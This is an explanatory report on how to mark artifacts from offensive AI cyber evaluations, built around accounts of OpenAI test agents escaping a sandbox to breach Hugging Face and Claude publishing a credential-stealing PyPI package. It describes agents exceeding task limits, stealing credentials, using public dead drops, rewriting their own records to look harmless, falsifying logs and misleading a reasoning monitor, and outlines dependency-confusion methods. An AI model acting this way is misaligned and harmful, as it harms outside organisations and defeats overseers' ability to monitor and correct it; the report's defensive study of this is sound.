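# Marking the outputs of offensive cyber evaluations so that responders can tell test debris from a real attack

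## What a test marker has to do

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system or a team of people can attack computers. AI developers and government institutes run these tests on new models to learn what a criminal could do with them. Companies also pay human testers to attack their networks and find the weak points before a criminal does. The tests leave behind evaluation artifacts, such as a file on a server, a package in a public software library, an account in an invented name, or odd entries in a log. The person who finds an artifact usually knows nothing about the test and can't tell much by looking at it, because the tester did what an attacker would have done.

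A marker is any sign, attached to an artifact or recorded elsewhere, that is meant to show the artifact came from a test. The need for markers became pressing in summer 2026, when AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and put a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). That summer, an agent at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

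### The tests and their debris

In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that a secret piece of information, the flag, is on another machine in the network. The model has to break in and fetch it by any method it can find. A cyber range is a larger simulated network on which an agent works through a long chain of steps by itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, counts the lack of defenders as a weakness of ranges. Without defenders, nobody on a range practises interpreting the debris an agent leaves behind.

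In company security, a red-team exercise is an authorised attack on live systems, often without warning to the defenders, whose reaction is part of the test. AI developers also use the term for having experts probe a model to find out what harmful help it will give. Only the company kind puts debris among real files from the start. Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges normally run in a sealed environment, and the evaluator removes their debris by deleting the virtual machines. A marker matters there only if something gets out, through a fault or because the evaluator deliberately allowed internet access, as AISI did so that its agents could download tools.

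Artifacts that leave the test environment are hard to clean up. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what its agents had left on the platform, and by then later agents had found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left there.

### From a find to a decision

A responder is a person or team who finds suspicious activity and must decide what it is and what to do about it. Many responders are analysts in a security operations centre, the unit that watches an organisation's networks. Others maintain free software as volunteers or work for a package registry.

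*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, describes how analysts decide whether activity is an incident. They examine the activity, match it against logs from other sources, and compare it with what others have reported about current attackers, including indicators of compromise (traces that help identify an intrusion, such as a file hash, a domain or an account name). They then compare what they know and what they are assuming with the organisation's criteria for an incident, and NIST tells them to consider known false positives at this point. If they declare an incident, responders check that it really happened, estimate how severe and urgent it is, and rank it against other incidents by likely impact instead of order of arrival. A marker would help most just before the declaration, when the response is still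 easy to call off.

Few finds get much attention. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied four years of network alerts at a US supercomputing centre with a nine-person security team. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts per day. About 0.01% were related to successful attacks, at least 27% to failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning the alarm correctly matched a security event that turned out to have a business reason. The proportions will differ elsewhere, since this centre's network is unusually open. Still, a marker that takes an analyst ten minutes to decode would go unread in a queue like that.

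Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* already use the label "benign true positive" for activity that is suspicious but not malicious, such as a penetration test. In such a case the detection tool has worked correctly, and the analyst still has to judge who was behind the activity. Microsoft advises analysts that they will generally want to ignore alerts from security tests and red teams, but should expect the same alerts again from actual attackers.

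### The two errors

A false alarm here means treating a test as a real attack. The responder takes machines off the network and may report the test to customers, regulators or the police as a break-in. The amount of work depends on how far the test got. Investigations of real, successful attacks at the supercomputing centre took 53 days on average, and 65% needed more than one analyst. A test that looks like a successful attack could set off the same work, though one phone call to the right person would end it early.

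False alarms also seem to make people worse at spotting real attacks. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues, who trained one group on simulated alarms that were 52% real and another on alarms that were 12% real. Both groups then judged a set that was 32% real. The 52% group caught more of the real attacks and raised fewer false alarms. None of the alarms came from an offensive cyber evaluation, but an analyst who keeps running into unmarked test debris gets something like the 12% group's training.

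A false dismissal is the opposite mistake, in which responders treat a real attack as a test and the attack continues. Yang and colleagues mention the breach of the retailer Target, where alerts fired in time but the security team did not act on them. Nobody mistook the alerts for a test, as far as their account shows, but ignoring a true alert has the same consequence whatever the reason. NIST warns that a superficial search for further signs of an incident can let it continue indefinitely on other machines without the organisation's knowledge. A false alarm tends to get corrected because responders keep investigating and will sooner or later find the tester, but they stop investigating after a false dismissal.

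### Four properties

A stranger must be able to find and read the marker. That person may be a volunteer who has the file open in a text editor and no access to the tester's tools. Plain words and a contact address would help them, but an attacker could copy both, and they may reveal to the model that it is being tested. Evaluators add realistic detail to their scenarios to see what a model can do in real conditions, and a file header announcing an exercise makes the scenario less realistic.

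A marker must also stay readable after someone copies, edits or compiles the artifact, or passes it through other systems. A comment in source code normally disappears when the code is compiled, and a list of file hashes no longer matches a file once a single byte of it changes. Agents make survival harder because they rewrite their own work as they go, sometimes to hide what they did. When people on GitHub publicly challenged the malicious code that AISI's agent had proposed, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Such an agent can't be relied on to leave a marker intact.

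The marker must also resist forgery, in which someone invents, copies or steals a marker and puts it on a real attack. Forgery does most damage where the marker silences alerts automatically, which is the first thing a busy team will want it to do. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traces a similar arrangement through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. It examines exclusions, which are clauses that stop a rule from alerting in some harmless circumstance. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years.

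Many of the exclusions are also easy to abuse. Of those that depend on a file's path, 64.1% let through any program with the right filename, which an attacker can choose without special privileges. Another 33.0% name a protected location, where an attacker would first need permission to write. The study covers the text of public rules, not what companies run. Still, a test marker written into a detection rule would be the same kind of exclusion, and if it were a fixed word, it would be as easy to abuse as the filenames. It would probably also outlast the test by years, because nobody is responsible for removing exclusions. Microsoft tells customers that every exclusion lowers their protection.

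Last, the marker should lead the responder to someone who can confirm it. Asking testers whether observed activity is theirs is called deconfliction. The responder has to reach the tester by a route that doesn't depend on the marker, such as a switchboard number from the organisation's own website, because a forger can supply a false phone number. The tester also has to know the answer, and may not. Anthropic searched about 141,000 evaluation transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and reported three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then added a fourth, from a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. If a responder had asked about that case in July, Anthropic might have said in good faith, but wrongly, that the activity wasn't its own.

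### Where the marker sits and who puts it there

A marker can be part of the artifact itself. It might be a canary string, which is a unique piece of text that lets people recognise copies of test material, or a provenance tag, which records who produced the artifact, when and in which test. ("Canary" can also mean a decoy password that raises an alarm when somebody uses it.) These markers travel with the file, so a stranger who finds it may see them, but anyone who edits the file can remove them.

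The owner of the target system can see a marker in the network traffic, such as a label on each web request, while the activity is under way. The marker does not help someone who later finds a file with no record of how it arrived.

The remaining place for a mark is a register, a record of planned or completed tests that a responder, or someone acting for the responder, can consult. Editing the artifact can't damage a register entry, and an attacker can't forge one without getting into the register or fooling whoever keeps it. But the responder has to know that the register exists, and the entry has to describe the test in enough detail to match it to what the responder found. An entry as vague as "some testing in July" would also match a real attack that month. Attackers could also use an open register to learn when to strike and whom to imitate.

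Either the agent or the harness can apply the marker. The harness is the software that runs an AI model as an agent, gives it tools and carries its network traffic. The agent can fit the marker to what it is making, for example by putting a note in a package description or choosing an account name that shows it belongs to a test. But it may leave the marker out, either by mistake or because the marker would get in the way of the task. The harness applies its label every time, regardless of what the agent does, and can write a register entry as it goes. However, it can label only what passes through it, and it can't add a label inside an encrypted connection unless it holds the keys. If the agent gains control of another machine and works from there, the harness doesn't mark anything that machine sends.

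### What a marker is worth: a worked example

How far a responder should trust a marker depends on how common tests are among the things responders find, a factor people tend to leave out. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with showing formally that when real attacks are rare, even a very accurate intrusion detector produces mostly false alarms. The same reasoning applies to test markers, except that tests are the rare event.

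The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that every find is either a test or a real attack, and that 1 in 1,000 is a test. Suppose that 90% of test artifacts still carry their marker when somebody finds them, and that 1% of real attacks carry a forged one. Out of a million finds, 1,000 are tests and 900 of those have the marker. The other 999,000 are attacks, and 9,990 of those have it too. So 10,890 finds carry the marker and only 900 of them are tests, about 8%. In general, with *t* for the share of finds that are tests, *s* for the share of test artifacts that keep the marker and *f* for the share of attacks that carry a forgery, Bayes' rule gives

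P(test | marker) = *t·s* / (*t·s* + (1 − *t*)·*f*)

If only 0.01% of attacks carry a forged marker, about 100 of the million attacks are marked, compared with the same 900 tests, so a marked find has about a 90% probability of being a test. Improving marker survival helps far less. If every test artifact kept its marker but 1% of attacks still carried a forgery, the probability would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

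For an unmarked find, the formula uses the shares without a marker, 1 − *s* and 1 − *f*. Of the million finds, 100 are tests that lost their marker and roughly 989,000 are attacks that never had one, so the chance that an unmarked find is a test is about 1 in 10,000. Before the responder looked for a marker, the chance was 1 in 1,000. This tenfold drop changes nothing in practice, since the responder already had good reason to assume an attack.

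Test debris is a larger share of suspicious finds where tests are common. A company in the middle of a red-team exercise might expect half of what it finds to come from the red team.

| Share of finds that are tests | Share of attacks with a forged marker | Chance that a marked find is a test | Chance that an unmarked find is a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8.3% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 90% | 0.01% |
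| 1 in 2 | 1% | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 9.1% |

During the exercise, a marker is good evidence that a file came from the test even if attackers forge the marker fairly often, and about one in eleven unmarked finds still comes from the test. The same marker on the same file can therefore justify different conclusions at the company that ordered the test and at a company that didn't.

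The forgery rate also changes over time. Attackers have no reason to copy a marker that nobody acts on, but they gain one once responders start closing cases because of it. A marker that began in the table's second row can then move towards the first.

If dismissing a real attack as a test does *k* times as much harm as treating a test as a real attack, dismissing a find is justified only when the chance that it came from a test is above *k*/(*k* + 1). At *k* = 100, again an illustrative figure, that threshold is about 99%, and the 90% marker falls well short of it. The marker does justify calling the tester early, while the suspect machine stays off the network.

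## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

On 13 July 2026 Hugging Face cut off an intruder that had been active in its systems for about two and a half days. When it announced the break-in three days later, it still did not know who was responsible. The intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in a sealed environment, but they broke out, inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions, and went looking for them there.

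The activity was both a test and a real break-in. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the agents took production credentials and four private code repositories, among other things. Hugging Face had to lock the agents out regardless of who had sent them, and a marker wouldn't have spared it that work. But a marker could have shown Hugging Face whom to call, and OpenAI could then have stopped the agents where they were running.

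### What the responders could see

The agents got in by uploading a dataset that made Hugging Face's processing servers run their code. From there they collected passwords and keys and moved to other machines. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's later findings, describes several security tools that produced warnings during the attack, but nothing combined the warnings into one urgent alert at the time.

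The responders' first public account is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. By then the company had used a language model to work through a log of more than 17,000 events, but it still couldn't name the attacker or the AI model in use. It said the software seemed to be built on an "agentic security-research harness". It considered that the model might be a commercial one whose safety rules the attacker had got around, or an open-weight one (which anyone can download and run) with no restrictions. It didn't mention the possibility that a developer was testing its own model with the safeguards turned down.

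The remark about the harness was a good clue but not proof, because criminals can also run security-research software. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police and brought in outside forensic specialists. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the break-in as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack, and nobody outside OpenAI had any reason to think otherwise.

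A fuller account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reprints its summary. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base. They reconstructed about 17,600 actions from these logs, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and compared them with the company's own records. Few responders obtain an intruder's logs, and even with them Hugging Face needed information from someone else to find out whose agents these were.

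### How the two investigations met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a timeline from OpenAI's later conference talk that dates this contact to 16 July. Neither company knew at the time that the break-in Hugging Face was investigating had come from OpenAI's own test.

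A separate alarm revealed the intrusion. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI reported odd behaviour by accounts on Artifactory, a server that stores software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents could install software without internet access, but the agents had used it to reach the internet. Investigators traced the alarm to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs that evening.

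They also found that agents had stored a file on the public platform of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to an account there that the agents had used to store stolen data and attack code. The account's files included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials so that it could rotate them (replace them so that the old ones stop working). Hugging Face answered that it had already rotated two of them because of the break-in it had suffered.

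After that first link, Hugging Face reported two more. Its investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement the next day, 21 July.

Each link between the two investigations was weaker than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI itself says only that the matching credentials made it possible that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The agents had left live credentials in public places, where another intruder could have found them. The Organization 1 account belonged to a stranger whose login details had leaked online before the agents found them, so other people could have been using it too. The hostname pointed to OpenAI, but an intruder's files can contain a victim's hostname as easily as the operator's, and OpenAI had just written in as a possible victim. Still, all three were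 unlikely to turn up in both investigations by coincidence, and OpenAI could check them against records of its agents' actions.

These were accidental markers, traces that identify a test although nobody left them for that purpose. They were hard to forge until the companies published them, because an outsider would not have known which credentials Hugging Face had rotated. But they were nearly useless to either company alone. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname, or whether anyone there recognised it.

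The delay mattered because the tests were still running. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out, agents took full control of a machine in OpenAI's research network. If the exchange on 17 July had included a list of indicators of compromise, and OpenAI had searched its logs for them, OpenAI might have stopped the runs before that happened. The police report was also harder to undo by then. The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that it was unclear, when OpenAI came forward, whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

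### A harness called CyberGym

The agents attacked Hugging Face from an outside machine named CyberGym. It was a harness, hosted on the cloud service Modal, for running and checking submitted code. CyberGym is also the name of a public benchmark of hacking skills related to ExploitGym, so anyone who traced the attack back to this machine would have found what looked like the name of a test.

On 30 July Hugging Face corrected its account of who had run what, and Dubach describes the changes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Neither ExploitGym's maintainers nor their servers were involved in OpenAI's test. An unknown third party had set up the outside harness and labelled it CyberGym, but it had an access point that the published CyberGym software lacks. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had left the harness open so that anyone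 on the internet could run code on it (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The label roughly identified the software but not who was using it. A responder who looked up the name would probably have written to the benchmark's developers, who could have truthfully replied that they weren't running a test. The responder might then have concluded that the intruder was a criminal. A responder who trusted the name would have reached the right answer only by luck, because the machine had nothing to do with OpenAI's test until the agents broke into it.

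The CyberGym name also appeared on attack code inside OpenAI's network. From 9 July, agents tried to make Artifactory store their own software image under the name of a trusted CyberGym image, and they succeeded. Any machine that requested the trusted image could then have received theirs, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The agents were apparently trying to take over the target machine to complete their task. Nothing suggests that they wanted to mislead investigators, but an investigator who relied on image names would have been misled.

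### What the agents left in public

Hugging Face lets anyone publish datasets, and the agents used public ones as dead drops, places where one party leaves material for another to collect. The security company HiddenLayer had been monitoring the platform and, according to its *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), copied 510 of the 544 objects in two of these datasets. The agents had uploaded the objects over eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. The objects included attack tools, output from commands and files stolen from Hugging Face.

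A few of the files pointed to a test. Five were left over from an earlier security evaluation by an AI agent, including its strategy notes and a transcript of its session. One tool searched Hugging Face's systems for the benchmark's name. But the intruder had stolen the five files from Hugging Face's own servers. A human thief who wanted the benchmark's answers would have taken them too, so they are better evidence of what the intruder was looking for than of who it was.

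HiddenLayer saw nothing in the tools that would distinguish the test from the work of an attacker with much broader aims. The tools included competent encryption and a crude eight-line program for stealing credentials, written on the same day, so their quality was a poor guide to who made them. HiddenLayer had the files and was writing after Hugging Face and OpenAI had both published their accounts, but it said its analysis could not independently prove where the files came from.

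The files also showed that the agents repeated a lot of work. They tried one exploit on six copies of the same server within six minutes, and they guessed filenames when they could have listed the directory. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face mentioned separating real damage from "decoy activity". Some of that activity may have been this kind of repetition, though neither company says so.

Hugging Face sent copies of the files to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and researchers who subscribe to it can still download them there. A responder elsewhere may therefore find one of these tools without seeing the repository page it came from, or any notice in the description there. A notice inside the file would still be present, but many of the recovered files are encrypted, and nobody could read a notice inside those without the key.

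An attacker who gets hold of the tools can use them as well. A responder who recognises one in a future break-in might wrongly dismiss the break-in as part of OpenAI's old test. The abandoned credentials carry a similar risk. One gave temporary access to a cloud account, and anyone watching the repository that evening could have used it before it expired. Another opened a database and had no expiry date. If a stranger had logged in with either, the activity would have looked like part of the test.

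Other agents reused what earlier agents had left behind. On 11 July a separate test run read four result files that earlier agents had put in a public dataset. On 19 July agents based on a different OpenAI model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to make themselves administrators. AISI had the same problem with its agents on GitHub. Reuse would make even a genuine provenance tag misleading, because code from the first run would still carry that run's tag when agents from another run used it.

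### What a deliberate marker would have changed

If OpenAI's harness had labelled the agents' network requests, the labels would probably have gone no further than Artifactory. The agents had no direct internet connection, so they got Artifactory to fetch things for them, and Artifactory sends its own requests. If OpenAI had instead added the label where traffic leaves its network, the label would have reached the outside harness on Modal, and whoever ran that machine could have seen it.

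Hugging Face would not have seen a marker that OpenAI added to its own traffic. The agents sent their commands from the Modal machine, and OpenAI's software had no control over what that machine sent. The agents also used public web services as go-betweens. In one case they had a website-screenshot service load a page that requested data from Hugging Face, then read the response from the screenshot. Hugging Face would have seen a request from the screenshot service. Even a hard-to-forge cryptographic signature on OpenAI's traffic would have been lost at the same point.

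Accounts were no better a place for a marker, since the agents had found 14 working credentials belonging to real Hugging Face users, and their uploads appeared under those users' names. The agents could have put a note in each dataset, and it might well have survived, since HiddenLayer recovered most of the files intact. But only the agents could have written it, and they were already ignoring the limits of their task. Hugging Face would also have had good reason to distrust a reassuring note inside a malicious dataset.

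The agents compressed and scrambled much of the stolen data and split it into pieces, which hid any text inside it. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and Hugging Face had to work out the key to find the rest. A text marker in the same traffic would have stayed hidden until Hugging Face had the key, well after it needed the marker.

OpenAI could have made its own logs easier to read by giving each test run its own Artifactory credential. Many runs shared one, which made them harder to tell apart. Separate credentials would have marked what each run did on the server, but only until late June, when agents found a way to give themselves administrator rights on Artifactory and created new accounts. They could then act under names that OpenAI had never issued.

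A register of tests, or one of the reporting duties that people proposed after the incident, would have survived all of this. If Hugging Face had been able to look up who was running AI hacking tests that week, the clue about a security-research harness could have led it to a short list of companies. But OpenAI would presumably have registered ExploitGym as a sealed test without internet access, and a responder might have crossed it off for that reason. Calling OpenAI might not have helped either, because it didn't yet know that its agents had got out. The contact on 17 July shows that reaching the right company helps little if nobody there checks. Dubach recommends that the person in charge of handling an incident at the testing company have a tested way to contact affected outsiders. Those outsiders also need a way to reach someone at the company who will search the test logs for a hostname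 or an account while they wait.

Even a perfect marker could have done harm at Hugging Face by delaying the response. The agents went from running code on one server to administrator control of several clusters (groups of servers managed together) in under 13 hours. If an analyst had seen a genuine OpenAI test marker on the first alert and lowered the alert's priority, the agents would have had that time to extend their access.

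On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring picked up a scan of its research network. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other machines. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. It rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet the next day. OpenAI doesn't explain the June advice, but knowing that the activity came from a test clearly wasn't enough to judge it safe. A responder who finds a valid marker still has to check whether the test is staying within its limits.

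### Records within an agent's reach

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research found that some agents falsified records of their own actions (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI reports that none of the attempts at falsification it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

Both findings are reasons to keep markers out of the agent's reach. If an agent writes a marker, or can edit the file that holds it, a responder should treat the marker as a hint at most and conclude nothing from its absence. An agent could remove a marker to hide a shortcut from an automatic grader, without considering the responder who later finds the file. The same caution applies to a provenance tag that the harness writes correctly but stores on a machine the agent controls. The harness should send a copy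 of the tag somewhere the agent doesn't control while the test runs, so that a responder can compare the copy with the original.

The second copy of the register has to be kept off the network that holds the first. On 19 July OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from the company's central store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm that day. A register with its keys in that store would have been exposed too. An outside organisation could hold the second copy and accept new entries without letting the testing company or its agents change old ones.

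## The malicious package Claude published on PyPI

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it stopped all its cyber evaluations and began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access. By 24 July it had found the first three break-ins, across six runs. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 had published a package on PyPI that stole passwords and keys from machines that installed it. PyPI had already taken the package down, and a public malware database had listed it, but there was no mention of a test in either the listing or the package.

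### How a package name becomes a way in

Anyone with a free account can publish a package on PyPI under any name that isn't taken. Programmers install a package by giving its name to pip, Python's standard installer. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) explains that a package can run its own code during installation and again when a program loads it. Anyone who installs a stranger's package may therefore run its code before looking at it.

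An attacker still has to get people to install the package. In dependency confusion, the attacker gives it the same name as a package people already try to install. Many companies write packages for internal use and keep them on a private server. If such a package appears in a company's instructions and its name is free on PyPI, an attacker can publish a package under that name, and any machine that looks for it on PyPI will fetch the attacker's version. An installer that finds both versions normally takes the one with the higher version number, so attackers often choose a very high one, such as 999.9.9.

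In Claude's task, a made-up company's setup instructions for new developers included installing a package called mlflow-ui. MLflow is a popular tool for managing machine-learning projects, but nobody had published a package under the name mlflow-ui. Claude reasoned that if it published one, the fictional company's systems would install it and Claude could obtain their credentials. Anthropic isn't sure whether the evaluators intended this solution.

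### The run

Irregular, an outside company, built the evaluations in which all the incidents happened. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude reached the real internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions and had settled on publishing the malicious package by about the 70th. It then spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked, and published three versions of the package.

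Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors, whose scanners install new packages to see what they do. One scanner leaked its owner's credentials, and Claude used them to get into that company's live database. The session timed out while Claude was preparing another malicious package.

In the second incident, which covered four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched the fictional target's. It took credentials and got into a database of production data. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. By the time of its report, Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the activity.

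In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude believed the real systems were part of the simulation, but in September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the PyPI run one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When scanners began installing the package, Claude took them for scripted actors in the exercise. An agent that reasons this way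 is unlikely to leave a note for a real responder, because it has concluded that there are none.

### What outsiders could see

Claude had disguised the package as part of MLflow. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), the package's entry in a public database of software flaws and malware, lists the author as "MLflow Community", with an email address at MLflow's domain. The package copied the machine's environment variables, where companies often keep passwords and keys, and sent them to an address on webhook.site, a service that receives and displays web requests. The package then downloaded and ran more code.

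In *Edition 14*, Hakan (2026) traced the package through PyPI's public log. An account called skydev-mirror-7719 created the project at 11:27 UTC on 18 July, and PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. Anthropic's figure is about an hour, perhaps because it counted up to the final removal. OSV's entry lists a publication time of 11:43, 16 minutes after the project was created. Anthropic credits PyPI's security systems with the removal, while *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), a report in the Austrian newspaper Heute, credits a Vienna security expert with discovering the malware and warning of it. Both could be right if PyPI's systems acted on the expert's warning.

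It took much longer to work out whose package it was. Anthropic gave PyPI the technical details in July but didn't publish the package's name, so other companies couldn't search their records for it. StepSecurity, which employs Sharma and also scans packages, had to write to Anthropic to confirm that it wasn't the victim.

Others guessed the package's name incorrectly. Corgea (2026), a software security company, called the package anthropickit a highly plausible match and reported that another firm, Aikido, had picked the same one. Anthropickit did steal keys during installation, but so does a lot of malware. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5755* (2026), it was aimed at developers searching for Anthropic-related tools, which would make the name bait. Its release date, 14 June, might have ruled it out, but Anthropic hadn't said when its own incident happened. For the same reason, AI Incident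 Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) dates the incident to 30 July, the day of Anthropic's report.

So for several weeks, people had reason to connect what was probably a real attack with a test. Corgea told readers to treat any machine that had installed anthropickit as compromised and to replace its keys, which was good advice whoever had made the package. A less careful company might have assumed that Anthropic had its stolen keys and would not misuse them. That would have been a false dismissal, even though nobody had forged a marker.

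Someone calling himself Boyd found the right name with the help of AI and posted about it in a Discord group on 6 September. Three days later Anthropic published the run's transcript, and OSV added a sentence to its entry attributing the package to Anthropic's AI agent. That sentence was a kind of provenance tag, but it came more than seven weeks late and didn't reach every copy of the entry. OffSeq's *mlflow-ui (PyPI) · Malicious Code* (2026), which reproduces the entry with data from late October, still has the old description, though it links to Anthropic's report. It also tells anyone who installed the package to replace their credentials, and the attribution gives them no reason to ignore that advice.

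### Who could have read a marker, and when

PyPI had the first chance to act on a marker. A marker should not have changed its decision about the package, because the package was stealing real credentials. But a notice with a contact address could have led PyPI to alert Anthropic or Irregular that same Saturday. Anthropic didn't find the run until the following week. Claude went on to use the stolen credentials and prepare another package, so an early alert might have prevented some of the harm.

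A notice inside the package would have come too late for the scanners, because installing the package ran its code. A scanner could have read a notice in the PyPI description first, but the only safe response would have been to ignore it. The vendor whose credentials leaked could have used the notice afterwards to find out whom to call, if it had detected the leak. The logins to its database would not have led it to the notice, because they used the vendor's own credentials and carried nothing from the package.

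Anthropic needed to trace the package to the run that produced it, and could have done so without a deliberate marker. The name mlflow-ui was in Irregular's scenario, in the transcript and, from 18 July, in OSV's public database. Irregular could have set an alert for any of its invented package names appearing on PyPI. The webhook.site addresses could then have confirmed the match, since they contain long random identifiers and Claude had written them into the code. They are also awkward to fake, because an attacker who reused the package would normally have to change the addresses to receive anything, and the new version would no longer match the original.

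Another advantage of this kind of search is that it doesn't depend on how the agent describes its situation. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed this incident, because Claude's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated and that no real harm was being done. Monitors that watch and block actions during the run reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

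### What the harness could have imposed

Claude wrote the package, chose its description and registered the account, so any marker in those places depended on Claude. The prompt could have included an instruction to put a contact address in anything Claude published. This probably wouldn't have hindered the attack much, because the fictional company's systems were expected to install the package by name, regardless of its description.

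Claude might not have followed the labeling instruction 1,400 actions later. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. Claude stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. By the time Claude published the package, the harness had also compacted the run's history once, replacing earlier text with a shorter version. Claude might keep following an instruction to add a label for longer than an instruction to stop, since it could add the label and still finish the task.

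A harness that can read the upload could add the notice itself by unpacking the package, inserting the text, repacking it and correcting the checksums. This makes sense only where the evaluators have allowed internet access on purpose, as AISI did. In a supposedly sealed test, a harness that recognises an upload to the real PyPI should block it.

In such a test it would be simpler to give the agent a PyPI account in the evaluator's name. Claude spent most of its session trying to get an account, so it would probably have used one it was given. PyPI's public log kept the name of Claude's account after the package was gone, and would have kept an evaluator's name too. However, the agent could still register another account. The evaluator's account would also give it an easy way to publish malware, so the evaluator would have to approve each upload.

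The evaluator could also supply the address that receives stolen data, on a domain registered in its own name. Analysts look for this address in any credential stealer, and OSV publishes it, so they would quickly learn whom to call. This marker is harder to exploit than a line of text, because an attacker who copied the address would send the stolen data to the evaluator. The attacker could still get the data by adding a second address, so responders would have to check for one.

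### Packages that claim to be research

Human researchers have tried dependency confusion on the real registries too. In 2021 Alex Birsan described how he had published packages under names that companies such as Apple, Microsoft and PayPal used internally. The companies had invited security testing through public reward programmes or private agreements. He stated in the packages' descriptions that they were for security research. The code sent back little more than the user name, the host name and the folder it was running in, which was enough to show which company was vulnerable.

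Anyone can write the same description. OSV's *MAL-2026-6551* (2026) covers a JavaScript package that its author called a "dependency confusion PoC" (proof of concept). It collected environment variables whose names contained words such as KEY, TOKEN and SECRET, and exposed cloud credentials and SSH keys to an outside address. The author may have been a thief or a researcher who went too far, but OSV lists the package as malicious either way, and counts the description as evidence that the author meant to impersonate an internal package. In OSV's *MAL-2026-6673* (2026), a comment in the code describes the data collection as "anonymous compatibility diagnostics", but the package gathered email addresses, the user's GitHub name and the company's network domain.

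PyPI's policy on package names, PEP 541, lists malware as grounds for removal and has no exception for research. OSV's analysts also go by what the code does, and a responder can do the same. Birsan's disclaimer was believable because his code took so little that a thief who copied both the disclaimer and the restraint would gain almost nothing. Judging a package by its code doesn't work if it downloads more code, as mlflow-ui did, because whoever controls the download can replace it at any time. Even an honest disclaimer on mlflow-ui shouldn't have reassured anyone, since the package really was stealing credentials.

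### Names that nobody else can claim

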